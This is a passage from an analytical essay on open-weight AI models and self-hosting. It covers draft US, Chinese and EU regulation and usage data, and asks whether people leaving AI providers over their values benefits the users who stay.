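Hashim and colleagues describe three congressional proposals to regulate AI developers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

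Even if a law treated open and closed models alike, a cautious official would have good reason to demand stronger evidence before approving the release of weights that nobody can take back. Liability for what strangers do with altered copies could also discourage Amazon from publishing weights. The effect on the supply of open models would depend on how capable a model has to be before the rules apply, and on whether a Chinese company that posts weights online counts as releasing them in the United States.

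### China

Because so many of the strongest open models are Chinese, a decision in Beijing could affect American and European users more than most of these proposals would. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

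The exemption protects what people can already download. It offers less assurance about the next flagship model, because even a simplified procedure could let officials delay or refuse a release. The ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and China gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its models. But if the government came to see a model as too valuable or too dangerous to share, Moonshot could not publish it, even if its business plan depended on doing so.

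### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed of these laws and already applies. The maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A free and open-source release is exempt from only the first two duties. 钛媒体 notes that on 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained full powers to enforce the rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

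The exemption covers fewer models than people might expect. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if some commercial users need separate permission. That seems to rule out Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Ergo. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences qualify.

The exemption also ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, whatever its licence. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

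*training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens*

Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold after training on about 30 trillion tokens. Alibaba said it used about 36 trillion for its Qwen 3 models in 2025, so a model of Ergo's size could easily qualify. The maker of such a model would have to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A company can do the testing before release, but it will struggle to track incidents involving copies it has no access to.

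Someone who modifies a model can legally become a maker. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. If the person can't find out or estimate that figure, they use a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. By the same formula, a hobbyist who retrains a 27-billion-parameter model with three passes over a thousand 500-token examples uses about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. She would have to repeat the job more than 100,000 times to reach even the lower threshold. A large company that retrains a model for months would need to calculate more carefully. The Act also exempts purely personal use from the duties it places on users of AI systems.

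A host that runs a model unchanged doesn't normally take on the maker's duties, but if it offers a chat service it must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The greater danger for European users is that makers will avoid the market. MiniMax's licence for H3, a recent video model, excludes the EU, Britain, South Korea and the United States. According to 虎嗅网, the company blames copyright lawsuits by Hollywood studios for the American exclusion and unsettled regulation for the other three. Organisations in those places can ask MiniMax for permission. Someone in France who downloads the model without permission can run it, but has no licence to use it.

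## Does it make the choice among AI values more real?

Even if few people run their own model, self-hosting could matter to everyone by changing how companies treat the customers who stay. This is hard to judge because there are no good figures on how many people have left a provider over its values or on what has changed for the rest, although there is plenty of data on how popular open-weight models have become.

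### Popular, mostly for other reasons

Open models are now ordinary tools for software developers. In a survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, although SlashData found that open models made it into finished products less often. Half used both, so only 29 percent relied on open models alone. In August, open models also filled most of OpenRouter's top ten, and DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests after Google had led for 51 weeks.

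None of this measures how many people left a provider because they disliked its values. A developer who puts Qwen into a shopping app is choosing for the app's customers, who may never learn which model they are using. OpenRouter's data covers only traffic that passes through it to a host, so it omits models that people run on their own computers. OpenRouter also ranks models by tokens, and a programming agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than a casual user does in months.

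Much of the appeal of open models is their low price. The Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla's figures, reports that open models account for 20 percent of tokens used and 4 percent of revenue. An average token from an open model therefore brings in about a sixth as much revenue as one from a closed model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that went through OpenAI's API at the end of March.

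Download counts are a poor measure of how many people run their own model instead of using a provider's. Hugging Face (2026) reports 13 million users in 2025 and more than 2 million public models, with Chinese models making up 41 percent of the past year's downloads. But companies' automated systems download the same files repeatedly, and the median downloaded model has only 406 million parameters, about one sixty-sixth the size of the Qwen model on Hegghammer's graphics cards. Models that small can sort documents and improve search results, but they are too limited to replace ChatGPT.

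Hosted models give the best sign that some people do leave over a provider's rules. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records up to November 2025. Role-play, which includes interactive fiction, games and adult content, made up about 52 percent of the tokens open models handled. Closed models' share of all role-play fell from about 70 percent in May to 42 percent late in the year. The researchers suggest that open models appeal to these users partly because they often have lighter content filters.

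The researchers didn't ask the users, though, and never saw the conversations. Software sorted a random sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts by topic, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The prompts came only from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Price could also explain some of the shift. But closed models kept most of the programming work, where filters rarely interfere, so the filters probably did matter. These users wanted fewer refusals. That is a value choice, but it is very different from wanting another political outlook, and Lee and colleagues' forum members rarely talked about politics either.

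### How many people run their own model

Nobody has counted the people who run their own models. LM Studio collects no data about its users, according to TechSpot's *LM Studio*, so it suits people who want privacy but has no user total to report. Ollama (2026), whose program downloads and starts a model with a single command, said in July 2026 that 8.9 million developers used it each month, twice as many as in January.

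Some of Ollama's users don't run anything at home. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* explains that Ollama also sells cloud access, with the same setup, to models too big for a laptop. The company gives no separate figure for local use. It reports almost a million new installations a week. If each were a new user, that rate would add about 26 million users in six months, but monthly users rose by only about 4.5 million between January and July. Even if installations were slower earlier in the year, many probably belong to people who tried the program once or to companies that install it on many machines.

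Household surveys have not measured how many people run their own models. In March, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. ChatGPT led with 31 percent, followed by Gemini with 21. DeepSeek had 1 percent, "Other" had 2, and 49 percent had used none. The list had no option for a model on the respondent's own computer. Someone who runs one might have ticked "Other", or might not have thought of it as a service. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey from October, defined "AI service" at the start as consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which probably discouraged self-hosters from mentioning their own models.

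Lee and colleagues counted 61,408 people who commented on the forum r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025. More than a billion people now use AI, so that is roughly six commenters for every 100,000 users. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that Meta's assistant alone has an alleged billion monthly users, probably because Meta built it into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

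That count understates local use, perhaps badly. Most people who read a forum never comment, many self-hosters have never visited this one, and the site is in English while much of the activity in the field is Chinese. The count also stops before Ollama's recent growth. Ollama's 8.9 million is just under 1 percent of a billion, though that figure includes its cloud customers and leaves out everyone who uses other software. Around one AI user in a hundred seems a reasonable guess, but it could easily be several times too high or too low. The number who left because of a provider's values must be much smaller.

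### Tiebout's assumptions, one by one

Tiebout's theory can still hold if few people move. It depends more on whether people could choose the model that suits them if they wanted to. The table covers the four of his assumptions most relevant to self-hosting.

| Assumption | Most people | Hobbyists | Large institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving costs little | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met |
| People know what they are choosing | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met |
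| There are many different options | Partly met | Partly met | Nearly met, if they retrain |
| One party's choice doesn't affect others | Met for most questions of taste and opinion, unmet for dangerous abilities | The same | The same, but also unmet for members who had no say |

A hobbyist who already owns a good graphics card can try a new model in an evening. Unlike the families in Tiebout's model, who must each choose one town, she can also use more than one model at once. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey used open and closed models together. This makes leaving a provider much less risky, but the provider may hardly notice a customer who only partly leaves.

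Most people face more obstacles than buying the hardware and setting it up. Many never chose a model, and running their own would not change what Google puts above its search results. Among the people in the Ipsos survey who had used Gemini, 47 percent had seen an AI-generated answer at the top of a Google search, while 39 percent had gone to Gemini's website or app. Of those who had used Microsoft's Copilot, 61 percent had used it inside another Microsoft product such as Word.

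Most people also use AI too little to gain much from spending an afternoon installing their own model. Of the AI users Ipsos surveyed, 34 percent had used it on only one day that week, and 62 percent had needed it for just one or two quick tasks even on their busiest day.

In theory, people who host their own models should be well informed about what they are choosing. Somin argues that people who vote with their feet have more reason to inform themselves than people at a ballot box, because their own choice settles the outcome for them. Members of r/LocalLLaMA do inform themselves to some extent. When someone posted impressive test scores for a model, experienced members accused the poster of choosing flattering tasks and reported failures from their own tests. But they were mostly testing ability, which shows up quickly in use. A slant on Taiwan that appears only in some character sets,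 like the one Ko found, can go unnoticed for years.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models from several parts of the world in all six official UN languages, and distinguished outright refusals from softer kinds of censorship. What a model refused to discuss or left out depended on the language of the question and the birthplace of the political figure in it. Few buyers would think to check either factor. The paper calls for companies to be open about their moderation so that users can make informed choices.

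No survey seems to have measured whether ordinary users know what values their assistant has. The nearest evidence is about privacy. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* from June 2026, 53 percent didn't know or weren't sure that companies use conversations to train AI. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy, so it benefits from such findings. Still, this is a single fact, usually stated in the terms of service. If half the public has missed it, far fewer can know how Claude and Gemini differ on abortion.

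**Range of options.** The choice is narrower than the number of models suggests. Hugging Face hosts more than two million, but about half have fewer than 200 downloads, and the top 200, or one in every 10,000, account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Many of the rest are compressed or lightly altered copies of the same few models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 models derived from it.

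Even people with the skill to run any open-weight model tend to choose the same ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 percent of the 2026 research papers relying on a single family of language models used an open-weight family. Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of those choices, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. The scientists presumably picked Qwen because it was good, free and available in convenient sizes. The Open Source Initiative points out that when reuse is this concentrated, a few developers' decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on their work.

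An institution that can retrain a model comes closest to meeting the assumption, because it can create an option that nobody offers. It is still limited by what remains in the weights after retraining.

The assumption that choosing a model affects only the person who chooses it largely holds for an assistant's tone and politics, but not for hacking and biology. It also fails when one party chooses for many. If a hospital installs a model that avoids discussing abortion, its IT department has made that choice for the patients.

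### What happens when only some can move

Rhode and Strumpf (2003), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, tested Tiebout's theory on real towns. They reasoned that as moving gets cheaper, people should sort themselves more thoroughly and communities should grow less alike. Moving in the United States became much cheaper between 1850 and 1990, but communities grew more alike, both in their policies and in resident characteristics that might indicate which policies people wanted. People had evidently moved for other reasons as well, such as work. If people pick AI models for price and ability, cheaper self-hosting could likewise have little effect on the variety of values.

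The Great Migration, which Somin often cites, is a hopeful case. Millions of black Americans left the segregated South, and although many were poor and had little schooling, they learned about conditions in the North from relatives, newspapers and recruiters. Somin argues that their departure also helped some who stayed, because employers who needed labour had a reason to treat black workers less badly. This effect depended on the people who left being numerous and hard to replace, and neither is true of people who run their own models.

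School choice is the closest parallel to an exit that only some people use, and researchers have measured what happened to the children who stayed. In 1981, Chile introduced vouchers that any pupil could spend at a private school, and more than 1,000 new private schools opened. In *The Effects of Generalized School Choice on Achievement and Stratification*, Hsieh and Urquiola (2006) compared about 150 municipalities and found no sign that average results improved, but they did find that the best pupils left the public schools.

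The results in Florida were better. Figlio, Hart and Karbownik's *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students* (2023) followed a scholarship programme aimed at poorer families. As the programme grew, pupils who stayed in public schools with more private competition nearby got higher test scores, missed fewer days and were suspended less often.

Chile and Florida differ in many ways, so comparing them can't prove why their results differed. One plausible reason is who left: Florida's programme gave a way out to families who otherwise had none, whereas Chile's private schools could select their pupils. In this respect, self-hosting looks more like Chile's system because it favours people with money and technical skill, while cheap hosted models look more like Florida's.

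### Do providers change to keep their customers?

Closed companies respond to open competitors most clearly on price and access. Cloutier and colleagues describe companies handing out "usage resets", which restore a customer's allowance early, as competition spread beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has also published its own open-weight models, the GPT-OSS series, which Hugging Face counts among Western efforts to offer an alternative to Chinese models. These models give people another option, but OpenAI still chose the values in them.

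The evidence on values is thinner. Aubakirova and colleagues think that developers noticed the demand for role-play and adapted their releases to it, for example by training models on dialogue and teaching them to stay in character. If they are right, demand for freer models would have changed which models are available, and anyone could use the results through a host. But the researchers name no company that changed what its models refuse, and their examples are more about how well models role-play than about whether they are allowed to.

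There appears to be no documented case of a closed provider relaxing a rule, or offering customers a wider choice of values, because people had left to run their own models. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users complained, but none of them could have run it themselves. Companies rarely explain such decisions, so an undocumented case might exist. Still, the fall in closed models' share of role-play should have been a strong test, because a provider that wanted those customers back had months to loosen its filters. Some providers may have been glad to lose them, since an erotic chatbot can embarrass a company that sells to businesses such as banks.

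Loyalty to the product further weakens users' threat to leave. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues put together, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it. If people who evaluate models professionally don't switch when an open model scores higher, Anthropic has little reason to fear losing them over Fable's tone.

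### Do other people use what the skilled ones make?

The evidence for this route is much stronger. Developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 17 percent of Hugging Face downloads before 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Most of them compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, and Hugging Face says they now influence much of what typical users can run. Someone who downloads a small model for her laptop is quite likely using a volunteer's version.

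On the forum that Lee and colleagues studied, this kind of help has accumulated. One member made KoboldCpp, a more stable version of a popular program for running models, after changes to the original kept breaking things. Another built a free imitation of the search service Perplexity that works with a local model, and later added features that people had asked for. Some members sell retrained models or set up private systems for businesses, so a firm without these skills can still benefit from them.

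An altered model can also reach people who don't install anything. TNG, a German consultancy that never trained a frontier model from scratch, combined versions of DeepSeek's models into new ones and put them on OpenRouter. In the year to November 2025, TNG's models handled 1.13 trillion tokens there, more than Moonshot's or Google's open models did. But TNG mainly wanted to get good answers faster, and its models' users weren't necessarily looking for different values.

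Open-weight models have a weak record of widening the choice of values in particular. The obvious candidates are the "uncensored" versions, but these can answer every question and still keep the original model's slant. Half the models on Hugging Face have hardly any users, and interest in a new one lasts about six weeks on average. Lee and colleagues cite research that describes users as nomads who move on whenever a newer model beats the last. A volunteer who spends months making a model fairer on abortion may finish after its users have left for a more capable one.

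No study seems to have found large numbers of ordinary people using a model retrained for its politics or ethics. Nothing technical prevents this. A hosting company could already offer such a model, and the woman who wanted Claude's view on abortion could try it without any technical knowledge.

### Institutions that choose for their members

An employer, a school or a government can change the assistant that thousands of people use without requiring them to learn anything. This already happens with closed models. In an Ipsos survey, 33 percent of Americans who said they used AI for work used a service their employer paid for or provided, and another 11 percent used both an employer's service and one of their own.

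Thomson Reuters offers the best documented case of an institution changing a model's values on other people's behalf. It tested the results in detail, but there is no published evidence that its customers asked for the change or prefer the new answers. Governments are also paying for alternatives. South Korea launched a national programme in 2025 that named five companies to build competitive models at home, and in February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. Hugging Face reports that people tend to use models most in the regions where they were made. This suggests that Korean users may well adopt the resulting models, but not whether they will like the models' values better than ChatGPT's.

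Smaller institutions can run their own models too. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a system that lets researchers interview people by chat using open-weight models on their own servers. The interviewees benefit without making any choice, because their answers never go to an outside company. The researchers wanted confidentiality, easier compliance with European data-protection law and a model that wouldn't change halfway through a study. They don't mention the model's values among their reasons, though an interviewer's values could considerably affect what people tell it.

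Institutions commonly cite privacy, law and cost as reasons to run their own model, then keep whatever leanings it came with. Most still buy a closed service. In the Ipsos survey, 10 percent of all adults had a Copilot subscription from an employer or school, while 2 percent had one for any service the survey didn't list. Ollama says its software is used within 85 percent of the 500 largest American companies, but one programmer running it on a laptop would be enough for a company to count.

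When an institution chooses a model because of the model's values, its members gain only if it chooses well or listens to them. A Catholic hospital could replace an assistant that evades questions about abortion with one that argues against it. Some of its nurses would be pleased, but others would be worse off, and they would have no more power over the hospital's model than they had over Anthropic's.

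### What would show that the majority benefits

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. If exit puts pressure on providers, they should relax their rules most where good open alternatives exist. Open models are much better in English than in Finnish, for example, so a researcher could put the same requests to ChatGPT in both languages before and after a strong open model comes out:

*effect of exit = change in refusals in English − change in refusals in Finnish*

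Suppose that refusals to write a violent scene fell from 40 to 25 percent in English and from 40 to 35 percent in Finnish. Subtracting the Finnish fall of 5 percentage points from the English fall of 15 leaves a fall of 10 points that the general trend doesn't explain. The comparison would work only if refusals in the two languages had been moving together beforehand. A company might also fix its English filters first, which could produce the same difference.

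Fewer refusals wouldn't be enough to show that most people had gained, because many users may like the present rules. It would help to repeat the approval ratings in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* after such a change, using only people who have never left their provider. If approval rose among both liberals and conservatives, the people who left would have helped those who stayed. If the company instead offered looser settings only to large customers who had threatened to leave, approval among everyone else wouldn't change.

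A volunteer-made model would be evidence of a more real choice if it had been retrained for its values, kept a large audience on a host for more than a few weeks, and still differed from the original in tests. For institutions, the evidence would be that members tried both assistants without knowing which was which and preferred the one chosen for them.

If the opposite happened, we would see complaints about a topic dwindle as the people who cared most about it left, while the provider's answers on it stayed the same. Complaints would also dwindle if users were content, so telling the two apart requires knowing who left and why, which nobody now records. Epoch AI's monthly poll, which began in October, could start collecting this information by also asking people whether they have run a model on their own computer and why they wanted to.
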